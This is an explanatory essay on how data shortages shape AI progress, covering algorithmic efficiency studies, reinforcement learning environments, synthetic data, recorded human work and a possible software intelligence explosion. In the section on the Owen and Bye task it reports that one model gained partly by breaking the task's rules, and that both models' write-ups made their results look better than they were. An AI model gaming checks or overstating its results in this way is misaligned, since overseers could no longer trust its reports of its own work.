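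Most of the collections are selections from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, so much of the progress came from making better use of a finite stock. OpenWebText held only about 9 billion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Patel and Han say a leading model can take in hundreds of trillions. Part of the growth in data came from a one-time move from Reddit links to the whole web. Davidson thinks that limits on the quantity and quality of text are already reducing the gains from larger pretraining runs, but that overall progress kept up in 2025 because new techniques such as reinforcement learning made up for the shortage.

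### Discoveries that pay off at scale

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) investigated Ho's other explanation in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. They tried to account for the 2024 estimate, which implies that language models became 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. They changed the features of a small modern model one at a time and measured how much more computation it then needed. Most features reduced the computation needed by less than a factor of two, and all of them together by less than a factor of ten.

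They then trained models of various sizes to compare the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with the LSTM, the design it replaced. The transformer was 7.9 times as efficient at one level of performance and 29 times as efficient at a higher one. The fitted curves imply that each tenfold increase in the transformer's training compute multiplies its advantage by about 2.4.

When the estimates are extrapolated to 2023 training runs, the switch to transformers accounts for a 352-fold gain. A new rule for dividing computation between model size and the amount of training text multiplies that by 3.7, and everything else multiplies it by about 2.6, for a total gain of roughly 3,360-fold. On a logarithmic scale, the transformer and the new rule together account for 88% of the gain.

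Measured algorithmic progress can continue for years without new discoveries. Gundlach and colleagues consider a company that keeps one modern transformer design and only makes its training runs larger. Its efficiency appears to grow by about 63% a year when measured against an LSTM, but not at all when measured against an ordinary transformer.

The new rule for dividing compute between model size and text also depends on data. Under guidance from 2020, a hundredfold increase in training compute needed only about 3.5 times as much text, with most of the extra compute going into a larger model. Research in 2022 found that model size and text should grow in equal proportion, so the same increase needs ten times as much text. Gundlach and colleagues treat this change as algorithmic progress, but a company can benefit only if it has the extra text.

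The largest model tested had only 29 million parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts), and the extrapolation covers about five orders of magnitude. If the difference between the two slopes were 25% larger or smaller, the total gain could range from 485 to 35,860.

| | Patel and Han | Gundlach and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | GPT-2, already a transformer | An LSTM of the kind available in 2012 |
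| Training text | A different collection for each year | The same collection throughout |
| Balance of model size and text | Best balance at every budget | A source of progress in itself |
| Measure | Scores on ten benchmarks | Loss |
| Scale of the main result | 10^19 operations | Extrapolated to about 10^22 operations |

Both results can be right because they measure different things. Gundlach and colleagues found the largest gains in the switch to transformers and in a better balance of model size and text. Patel and Han could not measure either gain, because they started after the switch and used the best balance throughout. Gundlach and colleagues trained every model on the same text, so they could not measure gains from better data. Their total is smaller than the 22,000-fold estimate by a factor of 6.5, and they name data selection as one possible reason. Both teams found that refinements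 to the transformer itself have saved little computation.

Gundlach and colleagues cite a comparison of text collections at 10^20 to 10^22 operations, in which one newly curated collection gave a tenfold gain in efficiency. Most older web collections were within a factor of three of one another. This suggests that curation can still help in runs up to a thousand times as large as Patel and Han's, though the runs for leading models are much larger still.

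### Recent progress at Anthropic

In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published the company's record of pretraining loss and wrote that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth in capabilities in recent years. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), his fellow co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, and many took far fewer.

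If Kaplan uses "algorithmic progress" in the usual way, the term includes better data. Algorithmic progress could then have contributed the most even if most of the gains came from better data. The loss record cannot show how much data contributed, because it reflects the combined effects of data, model design and training methods. It also leaves out reinforcement learning.

The compute figures are more informative about scale. If models improve without much larger training runs, the main reason cannot be that an old discovery gives a bigger advantage at larger scale. Ho made this argument about the industry as a whole, where capabilities had improved over a year with little growth in training compute, and thought better data was a more likely explanation. However, McCandlish gave only an upper limit, which leaves open how fast Anthropic's training compute actually grew.

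### Would the same progress continue in a self-improving loop?

Many forecasts rely on r, the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. In these models, with computing hardware fixed, progress accelerates if r is above one and fades if it is below. Suppose r has been 1.5 and better data supplied two-thirds of the gains, the share found in Patel and Han's experiment. If data stopped improving and everything else continued, r would fall to 0.5.

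But automating research could speed up work on data too. According to Patel and Han, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt replied that automated researchers could test many of the choices behind past improvements. They could train models on different selections of text and keep the selection that worked best. On that view, those improvements came largely from research effort, which AI would make abundant.

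Greenblatt's point applies best to choosing and cleaning existing text, because testing cannot select a description of a skill if nobody has recorded one. And if filters that help small models fail in large ones, the tests have to be large, so experimental compute becomes the scarce input. Epoch AI's *how fast can algorithms advance capabilities* describes a similar problem with algorithms. A team at the University of Chicago's XLab reviewed the literature, ran small-scale tests, and found that the biggest past advances needed large amounts of compute to develop and validate.

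Gundlach and colleagues' results could lower r even if data were plentiful. If training compute stopped growing, older discoveries would no longer become more valuable each year. Forethought used figures from an earlier version of Gundlach and colleagues' paper to calculate that efficiency would have improved about half as fast if training compute had stayed fixed. Almost all of that improvement would have come from the switch to transformers. In September 2026 Davidson conceded that such a slowdown would halve r and could very plausibly block a software intelligence explosion. Davidson classed this as a shortage of compute, not data.

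By late November Davidson thought the effect was probably small, because AI companies are likely to compare each model with a recent predecessor. In the earlier example, a fair test would use the 2026 methods to train a model with only the 10^25 operations used for the 2025 model. If the 2025 methods needed 2.5 × 10^25 operations to match that model's performance, the true gain would be 2.5-fold instead of 3.3-fold. The bias is modest because training compute only tripled between the 2025 and 2026 models.

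Davidson is guessing how companies make the calculation, and asks them to publish the figures needed to check it. The argument is also weaker for forecasts based on public estimates, which span many years of growth in compute. Scale could even have the opposite effect, because larger training runs may make new kinds of algorithm worthwhile, as Forethought points out. There could then be more improvements to find in an explosion that began with more hardware.

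Ho's higher estimate of software progress raises r, while the dependence on scale lowers it. On balance, Ho thinks a software intelligence explosion is less likely than before, but still possible. Ho adds that fixed training compute may be less of an obstacle if progress comes from better data, since a company might keep improving its data without larger training runs. Once the company has made good use of the existing web, further improvements would have to come from newly recorded human work or AI-generated data.

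## Can AI automate its own research without new data from people?

There are few records of how researchers work, partly because published papers rarely list abandoned experiments or explain how the researchers knew when to stop. To teach models this work, AI companies pay experts to record it or build environments where models can practise.

OpenAI's Project Mercury is an example of recording experts' work. According to Forethought, it reportedly paid more than 100 former investment bankers around $150 an hour to build financial models as training data. The equivalent for AI research would be to record an engineer working out, step by step, why a training run failed.

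### What a practice environment contains and costs

A reinforcement learning environment for research needs a task, the code and tools the model may use, and a program that scores the result. Training strengthens whatever behaviour led to high scores. OpenRSI, an early-stage open research project, builds such tasks from influential public projects in AI development. An agent tries to improve on a human-written training recipe, and a fixed checking program scores its attempts. OpenRSI uses the tasks to test agents, but a company could train models on similar ones.

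Practising research takes far more computing than practising a game. Transformer notes that AlphaZero, a game-playing program, mastered chess in only four hours of training because it could play simulated games very quickly. A single run of OpenRSI's pretraining task takes 18,432 hours on an H100, one of Nvidia's AI chips. A thousand attempts would take about 2,100 of these chips a year. Developers can set smaller tasks, but what the model learns from small experiments may not hold at full scale. Hiring more people to build environments would not remove the need for this computing.

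Long tasks also provide little feedback per step. A model may take hundreds or thousands of steps before it receives a score, and it can infer little from that score about which steps helped. Scoring intermediate steps would let the model learn more from each task, though Tom Davidson of Forethought expects that to be a one-time gain.

Specialist companies build many of the environments. Mechanize turns existing software systems into difficult tasks, and Scale AI has shifted from crowd workers towards experts with formal credentials. Suppliers' revenues give a rough idea of the volume. By mid-2026 Mercor, a marketplace for such experts, reportedly had annual revenue of about $2 billion, and Surge AI about $1 billion. Forethought warns that these figures greatly overstate the expert work that goes into leading models, because they include the platforms' margins, less skilled work and sales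 to other customers. AI companies also make data themselves. According to guesses reported by Transformer, this takes about 20% of their computing, which would mean billions of dollars at each company.

### Can money buy the data faster?

Peter McIntyre of Trajectory Labs told Transformer that human expertise is the main constraint on making environments. Somebody has to know what good work looks like and how a model might score well without doing it. McIntyre warns that developers who try to go too fast will "just produce slop". Filming experts at work doesn't easily solve this, because the recordings are probably too unstructured for current training methods.

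AI research involves coordinating dozens of projects and running computing clusters the size of small cities, as well as writing code, and people learn these skills through experience that nobody has written down. Tom Reed, a former GovAI researcher, thinks the first attempt to train on recordings of such work would fail, and developers would then need more time to learn how to use this new kind of data. In Reed's view, such delays could together add several years to the process.

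McIntyre's evidence comes from inside the industry, but the example of scarce red teamers concerns a specialised security skill, whereas the experts on AI research already work for the companies that want the data. Davidson points out that those companies can also watch their models fail at real research tasks and write examples or tests aimed at each weakness. This would mainly take time that their researchers would otherwise spend on research. Reed's estimate of several years is a judgement about how many things will go wrong, which no one has measured.

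How much data the companies need depends on how far practice at one task improves performance at others. Epoch AI has divided the research work of a leading AI company into more than sixty tasks. Developers might need to build environments for only a few of these tasks if skills carry over well, but for most of them if skills carry over badly. Davidson thinks skills learned through reinforcement learning still carry over only to a fairly limited extent, and accepts that data shortages could significantly delay the automation of AI research.

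Other shortages may become apparent only when AI research reaches the point where they matter. According to AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, developers did not realise how important good environments were until they found that these could teach models to make use of longer thinking.

### When can models make their own data?

A model that solves a mathematics problem in one attempt out of ten will almost certainly solve it at least once in 50 attempts. If a program can pick out the correct solution, the next model can train on it and become more likely to solve similar problems on the first attempt. *The low hanging fruit of AI self improvement* describes the general method, in which developers generate many outputs, or let a model work on a task for a very long time, and train the next model on only the best results. This works because checking an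 answer is often easier than producing one.

Training on model output without selection can make models worse. Suppose a technique appears in one of every 1,000 documents, and a model writes 1,000 new documents, each with the same 1-in-1,000 chance of mentioning it. There is a 37% chance that none of them does, in which case a successor trained only on those documents won't learn the technique. Each generation can lose more of the rare material this way and also copy the previous generation's errors. Keeping human text in the training data puts the rare cases back. Davidson notes that, with current methods, purely synthetic data often does worse than a mixture that includes some human-made data.

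The checker's accuracy limits how much selection helps. Suppose a checker accepts every correct answer but also 5% of wrong ones. If the model is right in 10% of its attempts, about 31% of the accepted answers are wrong. On harder problems, where the model is right in only 1% of attempts, about 83% of the accepted answers are wrong. The same checker therefore produces much worse data on the problems where the model most needs to improve.

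In the survey *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, Wen (2026) names feedback quality as one of the central constraints. The systems surveyed can retain useful changes and, in limited settings, get better at producing further ones, but none has shown reliably accelerating self-improvement.

Extra thinking time can also raise the quality of synthetic data. A model works on a problem for hours, and its successor trains on the result until it can produce work of that standard quickly. The successor then spends hours on a harder problem. This process, known as iterated distillation and amplification, takes a lot of computing power, and developers still need evidence that the extra time produced a better answer.

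The Google DeepMind report *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin et al., 2026) suggests that AI may get past a shortage of high-quality data relatively smoothly by learning from its own actions in simulations and the real world. This is easiest to believe when an action has a quick, clear result, as when a program passes or fails its tests, and harder to believe for choosing a research question, which has no such result.

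### How agents handle open-ended research

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on the central questions of two unpublished papers, so that the agents could not look up the answers. One question was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was how to detect when a table of data no longer resembles the data a model is meant for. Claude Opus 4.8 had six days for each project, $3,000 to spend on running the model, and further computing for experiments. Researchers who had written the original papers graded the results as they would submissions to a leading conference and rejected both, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

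The agents handled the engineering well, repairing crashed machines and running hundreds of experiments, although nine of the 11 collaborators who gave a prediction beforehand had expected errors that the agents could not resolve. The agents' judgement was much weaker. In the personas project, the agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. Both agents gave up their most ambitious ideas within ten hours, after testing them on small or artificial datasets, and both finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

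A repeat of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra and different software for running the agent reproduced nearly every failure. The agent made the opposite budgeting mistake, though, spending the full $3,000 in just over two days and leaving about 100 hours it could not use, according to R&D World.

The study also suggests one way companies might train research judgement. A separate AI reviewer, which saw only the finished paper, never recommended acceptance in fifteen rounds of revision and raised many of the objections the experts made later. If AI reviewers can tell good research from bad, companies could use their scores as a reward to train models on open-ended research, much as they do on mathematics. But both papers were poor, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have looked just as accurate.

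Settling this would require a test that also includes good research. For example, AI reviewers could choose the better of two proposals that experts had already ranked. If the reviewers agreed with the experts only slightly more often than chance, almost half the verdicts used to train models would be wrong.

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a clearly scored Epoch AI task in which each agent had to invent a technique for the later stages of training that would beat a strong existing method. Each agent had 3,000 hours of chip time and no internet access. The standard for comparison was Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a recent human invention in which a model teaches itself from its previous mistakes. Neither GPT-5.6 Sol nor Claude Fable 5 had seen the SDPO paper.

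Sol achieved 35% of SDPO's gain on a generous reading, but its method made training much slower and some of the gain came from breaking the task's rules. After correcting for both, Owen and Bye put the figure at 15%. The method also seems to be copied from earlier work. Fable 5's technique did not improve performance. Both models repeated nearly identical training runs, which makes a high score by chance more likely, and their write-ups made the results look better than they were. People would have to check such work closely before using it to train the next model.

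A shortage of data on research judgement could explain these failures, but so could other causes. Recordings of researchers deciding to drop an idea are scarce, and the agents made such decisions badly. But the agents also broke explicit rules on how long to explore and how many pages to write, and it is far from clear that more recordings would fix that. A direct test would be to train a model on recorded research decisions and then give it new questions of the same kind.

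The samples are also very small, and the graders in the study by Kirgis and colleagues knew that AI had written the papers. It is unclear how much AI progress depends on open-ended research. Success at making models faster and cheaper is easy to measure, and agents are already good at this work. Two of the study's leaders write for AI as Normal Technology, where they argue that such work can speed up progress but will not by itself lead to explosive progress. They were known for this position before the study and disclose this.

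People still set research priorities and judge which ideas to pursue, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (November 30, 2026). But research can speed up before AI takes over all of these decisions. Davidson expects that when a company's AIs can match its human researchers overall, people will still do the parts for which there is least data. Davidson roughly estimates that the AIs and people together could do ten times as much research labour, which would make software progress about three times as fast and overall AI progress about twice as fast.

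### What if nobody has written about the new methods?

AI that reaches this point will have learned to do research from people. Today's models understand the transformer because they have read the original paper and millions of posts, tutorials and programs that explain or use it. If AI invents something equally important, there will be no such material about it. Existing reinforcement learning environments will also become less useful as AI changes how research works or introduces new programming languages. Davidson calls the resulting loss of ability a "paradigm tax" and thinks it could temporarily push AI back below human level at research.

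AI could write up each invention and add the document to the next model's training data, but Davidson thinks this would help only a little because models need so many examples. Current language models learn from roughly 100,000 to a million times as much text as a person takes in over a lifetime. AI would have to write many varied explanations and working examples for each new technique. A company could also avoid techniques that are hard to teach, but it would then miss some of the best ones.

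Epoch AI's experiment is a small test of Davidson's argument. By the time Owen and Bye finished, newer models had come out whose training data probably included the SDPO paper. GPT-6 Astra rebuilt part of the method and got the highest score of any model, but still fell short of the original. Claude Fable 5.1 tried to implement the method and stopped after several negative experiments. Training on a description of the technique was therefore not enough for the models to use it well, as Davidson's argument predicts. However, the experiment covers only one technique, and poor persistence could explain part of the result.

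The tax should disappear once AI learns new ideas from as little material as people do. Thousands of copies could then study and practise a new method in parallel, and AI would probably adapt faster than human researchers, who also have to learn each new method. A commenter on the essay in Forethought's newsletter doubted that AI could accelerate before then, arguing that good research judgement soon goes out of date and a slow learner cannot keep renewing it. If so, the tax would limit the research judgement that AI needs to escape it, and people would have to stay closely involved for longer.

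### Raising data quality above the best experts

Companies have improved their data partly by removing poor text and hiring better experts. Both methods rely on skill that people already have or have already put into their work. Once a model matches the best experts, the company has no one better to record. Davidson calls this level the human-quality ceiling, and expects data quality to rise more slowly above it because AI will have to create better examples from scratch.

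Reinforcement learning already produces some data of superhuman quality, because an expert can often set a problem that no person can solve and still recognise a correct solution. Models can produce more such data by thinking for longer. Both methods need more computing power than copying an expert does, and the supply of chips does not grow in a software intelligence explosion.

Davidson also gives a reason to think the effect is small. In many areas, data quality has been approaching the ceiling for years, and software progress may not have slowed in those areas. If quality gets gradually harder to improve as it nears the ceiling, past trends already include some of that difficulty. Progress might even accelerate more than those trends suggest once quality passes the ceiling. But Davidson leans towards a more sudden change, because extracting knowledge that people already have is different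 from creating data that nobody could have supplied.

### Would each step still be faster than the last?

Davidson expects the two slowdowns to be fairly minor, and would be surprised if they made a software intelligence explosion take more than twice as long. In the essay's example, AI would need four months to go from human level to somewhat above it, and one more month to reach superintelligence. If data shortages make every step 50% longer, the steps take six months and one and a half months, so progress is slower but still accelerates.

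The conclusion depends on the assumption that the shortage lengthens every step by the same proportion. The table uses invented numbers to show what happens under other assumptions. Without a shortage, each step would take half as long as the one before.

| Effect of data shortages | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Step 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8 months | 4 | 2 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Every step takes 50% longer | 12 months | 6 | 3 | 1.5 | 0.75 |
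| Every step takes one month longer | 9 months | 5 | 3 | 2 | 1.5 |
| Steps take 1.5, 3, 6, 12 and 24 times as long | 12 months | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 |

A fixed delay of one month in each step hardly matters at first, but it means no step can ever take less than a month. Such a delay could arise if every new method required fresh recordings of people, or an experiment that cannot run any faster. But better software could shorten the work of writing new synthetic examples, along with the rest of the research.

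In the last row, the burden doubles at every step and cancels the acceleration. This could happen if checking became less reliable as AI's work moved further beyond what people understand, or if each improvement in data took far more thinking than the one before. Davidson argues that losing human examples makes every later step harder by roughly the same amount. That is plausible for the loss itself, but it does not show that AI can keep making and checking better examples without an increase in the relative effort required.

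Davidson's argument also assumes that progress would accelerate if data were plentiful. If collecting data slows every step by the same proportion, it doesn't change whether progress accelerates. In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill estimate that, with limited computing power, the returns to research are too low for progress to accelerate. If that estimate is right, each step would take longer than the last even with unlimited data.

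## Would AI trained inside a data centre be able to do other work?

Even if recursive improvement accelerates, the resulting AI will have practised mainly AI research and related skills such as mathematics and programming. Two essays from 2026 disagree about what else it could do. Reed (2026) argues in *The Goodhart Singularity* that AI companies will have to deploy their models throughout the economy before the models can master most jobs, a slow and expensive process. Tom Davidson of Forethought, writing four months later, expects a software intelligence explosion to yield a system that learns new jobs from as little experience as people need. It would still need data on each job, but he thinks companies could collect it within months.

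Davidson does not name Reed but answers most of the points Reed makes. *Automation's Asymptote*, from the investor newsletter MBI Deep Dives, welcomed Reed's essay as a simple counter to fears of mass automation.

### Practice and the records it needs

Reed begins with how uneven AI's abilities have been. Models outscored Stanford law graduates on the bar exam but were not close to being able to practise law, and they consistently lost at noughts and crosses. Reed explains this by saying that models get good at whatever they have had the chance to practise. Mechanize says that one engineer spends a week building each of its reinforcement learning environments, to fix one failure seen in a leading model. Reed takes such piecemeal repairs as a sign that skills carry over poorly from one task to another.

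In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Dwarkesh Patel (2025) draws a similar conclusion from what AI companies buy. He argues that a company would not need to teach its models to make PowerPoint slides if it expected to automate AI research soon and to get every other skill from the result. But it might teach them this just to earn money in the meantime. A reader of the Dwarkesh Podcast site suggested that OpenAI hired bankers to build a specialised product for high-paying customers. If so, the hiring is weak evidence of how far the company expects skills to carry over.

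Practice also requires records of the work being done, and Reed thinks these are missing for most work. Code is the main exception, because the text is the work itself. The web has plenty of commentary and advice about raising money for a start-up, but no record of the steps somebody took to do it. Reed compares training on such text to teaching AlphaZero from chess commentary instead of games. Claude writes persuasive strategy advice for the board game Dominion but isn't great at playing it.

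Reed also asks how well models could program if the internet had never existed. Reed guesses that reaching today's level would have taken tens of billions of hours of human labour. Ten billion hours is about 5.6 million years of full-time work. Reed argues that most kinds of work are now in the position programming would have been in without the internet.

The argument is strongest for work that leaves few records, such as nursing. Office work produces emails, drafts and logs of who changed what, which means that much of the record already exists, but it is stored on company servers.

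### Can better learning make up for missing records?

Reed argues that greater sample efficiency cannot help where no data exist. Davidson accepts that AI would need some real data on each job, so they disagree about how much it would need.

Davidson sees several ways for AI to learn from as few examples as people do. Training from scratch could become more efficient, though Davidson is unsure it would catch up with human learning. Models can also learn a skill from material they read while working, without being retrained. This already takes far less data, and Davidson expects it to improve greatly if models can store and reuse internal "thoughts" as well as words. AI could also supplement a small set of real recordings with synthetic data, or search for an entirely new approach to learning.

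Reed told Transformer that even a very good automated researcher would probably struggle to find new approaches. Patel finds it implausible that a system without a child's ability to learn could work out how to build that ability. But inventors can build machines with abilities they lack themselves, as they did with aircraft.

Davidson's main argument rests on the difference between a trained network and the algorithm that trained it. AlphaZero's algorithm can master either chess or Go, even though a network trained on chess cannot play Go, just as a physicist who cannot practise medicine has a brain that could have learned it instead. AI researchers could therefore develop an algorithm on some digital tasks and test it on very different ones, such as World of Warcraft, specialist accounting software and old government computer systems. They would also try it on a few real jobs, and keep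 revising it until it worked well on new tasks.

Davidson gives three examples of algorithms that have made such a move, without figures for the data each one then needed.

| Learning algorithm | Developed for | Also learned | What the new skill required |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | One board game | Other board games | The rules and a vast number of practice games |
| The transformer | Text | Images, audio and robot control | A large new dataset of each kind |
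| Human learning | Survival as hunters | Reading, mathematics and physics | Years of teaching and practice |

In the first two cases the algorithm carried over, but learning the new skill still took a lot of data. AlphaZero could generate its own data by playing simulated games, each with a clear result, but an AI learning hospital work could not practise this way. When engineers applied the transformer to robot control, they still had to collect robot data. These examples are good evidence that one algorithm can learn very different things, but they are weak evidence that it could learn an unfamiliar job from a few months of recordings.

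Davidson's case therefore relies heavily on the example of human learning. Evolution did not select people for their ability to do string theory, whereas AI companies could measure how well a learning algorithm carries over to other work and try again when it fails. But human learning evolved in the physical and social world and then spread to tidier, symbolic subjects. An algorithm developed in a data centre would have to spread from those subjects to the physical and social world. A reader of Forethought's newsletter agreed that learning algorithms carry over further than trained models, but put more weight on the difficulty of fitting AI into workplaces and gathering data there.

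### Learning rules that computers have discovered

Researchers have tried a small version of Davidson's plan. In reinforcement learning, a learning rule determines how an agent changes after good and bad results. People usually write this rule, but *Discovering State-of-the-art Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Oh, Farquhar and colleagues, 2025) describes how a computer discovered one. Agents trained on a set of games using a candidate rule, and the computer adjusted the rule to raise their scores. According to *Paper Notes* (2026), a summary of the study, a rule discovered on Atari games beat the hand-designed rules on those games and also worked in unfamiliar environments such as the game NetHack. A second rule, discovered in a more varied set of environments, performed even better.

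Earlier attempts were less successful. *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2020) tested a learning rule discovered on toy tasks on Atari games. *Discovering General Reinforcement Learning Algorithms with Adversarial Environment Design* (2023) still reported a "significant generalization gap" when such rules were used in new environments.

Gaspard (2026), in *GREMLIN*, discovered a rule on sixteen games built from random neural networks, a kind of game that a computer can generate in unlimited numbers. The rule carried over almost fully to four more games of the same kind, where agents using it closed 96% of the gap between random play and DQN, a standard hand-designed method. On each of six games designed by people, they did better than agents using the untrained rule but worse than DQN.

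Gaspard suggests that the random games may have taught too little about long-term reasoning, because they gave a reward at every step and ended after 128 steps. In Acrobot, one of the human-designed games, a player has to build momentum to reach the goal. After 500,000 steps, agents using Gaspard's rule had almost never succeeded, while DQN was close to its final score. By 4 million steps, four of the five agents had learned to reach the goal.

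Four million steps of an Atari game amount to about 74 hours of play at normal speed, so a discovered rule can carry over to a new game and still require a lot of practice at it. A larger effort might do much better, because Gaspard made only one run, and Oh and colleagues used about 150 times as many steps to reach the best version of their Atari rule.

### Markets and test scores

Some data do not exist until people act. Reed takes this point from the economist Friedrich Hayek, and notes that Ludwig von Mises made it earlier. Consumers reveal what they want only when they choose what to buy, so a simulator in a data centre cannot produce data on how they will respond to a product that nobody has sold yet. Sceptics quoted by Transformer add that a model needs data from a messy setting to understand it, and must understand it before it can simulate it.

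People entering a new market face the same uncertainty. Nobody knows how customers will respond to a new restaurant before it opens, yet some people open good ones. AI would also have to enter a market to learn from it, but many copies could enter at once and compare results.

Without access to real work, an AI company has to judge progress by tests. Reed's title refers to Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. The essay cites SWE-bench, a programming test on which the software's maintainers would reject almost half of the changes that automatic graders accept. Programming has unusually good automatic checks, so tests of management or diplomacy could be even more misleading.

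Davidson's plan avoids part of this problem. The company would only have to test how quickly its model learns tasks that played no part in designing the algorithm, not whether the model is a good diplomat, and that test is harder to game. But if all the test tasks give quick, clear results, the company may select an algorithm that depends on getting such results. Trials on real jobs would expose this weakness, but some would be slow, since a four-month trial can't show whether an algorithm learns to make good ten-year investments.

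### What would a thousand recorded workers supply?

Davidson estimates that if 1,000 people in a job recorded their screens and wore head-mounted cameras, AI would have 300 years' worth of experience within four months. Four months of work by 1,000 people is about 333 person-years, or 600,000 hours at 1,800 working hours a year. That equals a little over eight 40-year careers.

The recordings would be ample for an AI that learned as efficiently as a person. A trainee who becomes competent in three years has worked 5,400 hours, and the recordings would hold about 110 times as much experience. An AI that needed 1,000 times as much as the trainee would have only a ninth of what it required. Reed's guess for programming without the internet is ten billion hours, almost 17,000 times what Davidson's workers would record. Both estimates could be right, because Reed assumes today's learning methods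 and Davidson assumes methods not yet invented.

Paying the workers looks manageable. If each received $20 an hour on top of normal wages, recording one occupation would cost $12 million. Recording a thousand occupations would cost $12 billion and involve a million people.

The four-month period is a more serious limit. All 1,000 workers would be recorded over the same four months, so the recordings might contain no harvest, year-end accounts or recession, and adding more workers would not help. The recordings also could not link a decision to a result that takes more than four months to appear. For example, they could show a bank employee approving a mortgage, but not the borrower defaulting three years later. Banks' old repayment records would fill some of this gap, but schools know much less about how their former pupils turned out.

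Other events strike workers at random, and here more recordings do help. The table assumes that the events are independent of one another.

| How often one worker meets the event | Expected examples in 333 person-years | Chance of no example |
|---|---|---|
| Once in 10 years | 33 | Almost zero |
| Once in 100 years | 3.3 | 4% |
| Once in 1,000 years | 0.33 | 72% |

In a profession with a million members, even the rarest of these events would happen about 1,000 times a year. Pilots practise rare emergencies in simulators, and AI could do the same when people understand the emergency well enough to simulate it.

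Recordings also miss judgement that experts cannot put into words. Patel describes a biologist who had to decide whether dots on slides were macrophages, a type of immune cell, or only looked like them. The answer depended on how that laboratory prepared its slides. An AI researcher replied that training a model to do this would be easy. But the model would need separate training for another laboratory or for the next small task.

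Davidson allows for skills this specific. AI would have to shadow the one person who does the job, as an apprentice does, which would take longer. Apprentices also learn by trying the work themselves and being corrected, which no recording of another person can provide.

### Who controls the records of work?

Firms own much of the most useful data, and they have good reason not to share it. An AI company that trained a model on one manufacturer's records could sell the resulting skill to that manufacturer's rivals.

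Davidson thinks an AI company could offer the firm more than it ever expects to earn, perhaps in the AI company's own shares, because the data would be worth more across the whole economy. Some chief executives would still refuse because they want to run their own business, and others might hold out for more money.

Davidson illustrates the second case with three firms that each earn $1 a year. If all three sell their data, the industry's yearly profit rises from $3 to $9. If only two sell, it rises to $5, but the third firm controls the scarce resource and takes $4. The two sellers share the remaining $1, half their earlier total, so no pair wants to sell alone. A deal among all three is also unstable, since at least one firm would receive $3 or less and could get $4 by refusing. Davidson is unsure how realistic the example is.

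Davidson thinks exclusive arrangements are more promising. The AI company would train a model on one firm's data and let only that firm use it. The firm would keep its advantage, but the model would learn from fewer people. In four months, a firm with 50 engineers would supply about 17 person-years of experience instead of 333.

A separate model for each firm could also be expensive to run. Dwarkesh Patel's *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning* (Dwarkesh Podcast, August 2026) estimates that a model runs efficiently only when it handles thousands of requests at once. A large company could generate that many, but a person with a private model might use computing power less than a hundredth as efficiently. Small add-ons to a shared model might avoid this cost.

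Firms may also doubt that the AI company will keep its side of the agreement, and employees may resist training their replacements. Davidson expects the law to cause real delay mainly in heavily regulated industries, because firms already let cloud providers handle sensitive data, and training could take place on a firm's own systems. Davidson argues that in competitive industries, one firm's success with AI would make it very hard for the others to keep refusing. Public hospitals and monopolies would face much less of that pressure.

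Reed concludes that organisations with records of real work have far more bargaining power than they realise. Reed says Ukraine is already using this power, and that Europe, with its long history of science and industry, could too. AI companies could avoid bargaining by building their own factories and filming the workers, but this would be expensive, and they would still learn only as fast as the factories operated. Jobs may also change as AI takes over parts of them, which would make older recordings less useful.

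### Learning on the job

Patel expects AI to improve mainly by learning as it works. On the Dwarkesh Podcast website (2025), Patel compared current models to a series of saxophone students who each get one attempt and then leave notes for the next. No notes would let a beginner play well. A model capable of continual learning, which means it keeps improving through its own work after release, could build on each attempt. Copies in different workplaces could also pool what they learned, so one system would in effect learn every job at once. Patel calls this a "broadly deployed intelligence explosion".

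Ryan Greenblatt replied that reinforcement learning could come to work much like human learning, in which people notice when something went well or badly and adjust. Models judge their own work less reliably and learn less from each attempt, but Greenblatt considers these differences of degree and sees AI improving at both. An author of *AI 2027*, a scenario in which automated research leads quickly to superintelligence, thought that automated research would bring continual learning years sooner than Patel expected. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*, argued that AI would transform the economy even without continual learning, because people would find ways to build around what existing models can do.

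Some Anthropic researchers were also more optimistic. According to Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in August 2025 that some evidence suggested the problem was easier than it seemed. Sholto Douglas, a researcher there, predicted a satisfying solution in 2026. In August 2026, Patel still described continual learning as yet to come.

Patel expects AI companies to compete for access to workplaces once models can learn on the job. They might offer discounts to firms that let models train on their work, or withhold their best models from firms that refuse. Firms would also find it harder to change supplier, because a new model would lack the old one's experience at the firm.

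Each additional workplace would probably teach the system less. Patel suggests that the first thousand AI consultants would learn a lot, while the millionth might see nothing important that the others had missed. A reader replied that AI research and physical work have so many unusual cases that even the billionth copy would see something new. If that is right, deployment would remain useful for a very long time, and four months of recordings would leave out much of what experts eventually encounter.

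## What do robots and self-driving cars show about gathering data from scratch?

Reed and Davidson disagree about how much data AI would need to learn work that nobody has recorded. Robotics companies already face this lack of recorded data, and self-driving car developers have worked on the problem since 2009.

### Why robots have no internet

A language model can learn from text that people wrote for other reasons. A single web page yields many examples, one for each word the model must predict. A robot needs examples that pair what its cameras saw with the motor commands that should follow. In *How to Train Your Robot*, Potter (2026) points out that no public stock of such recordings compares with the text on the web.

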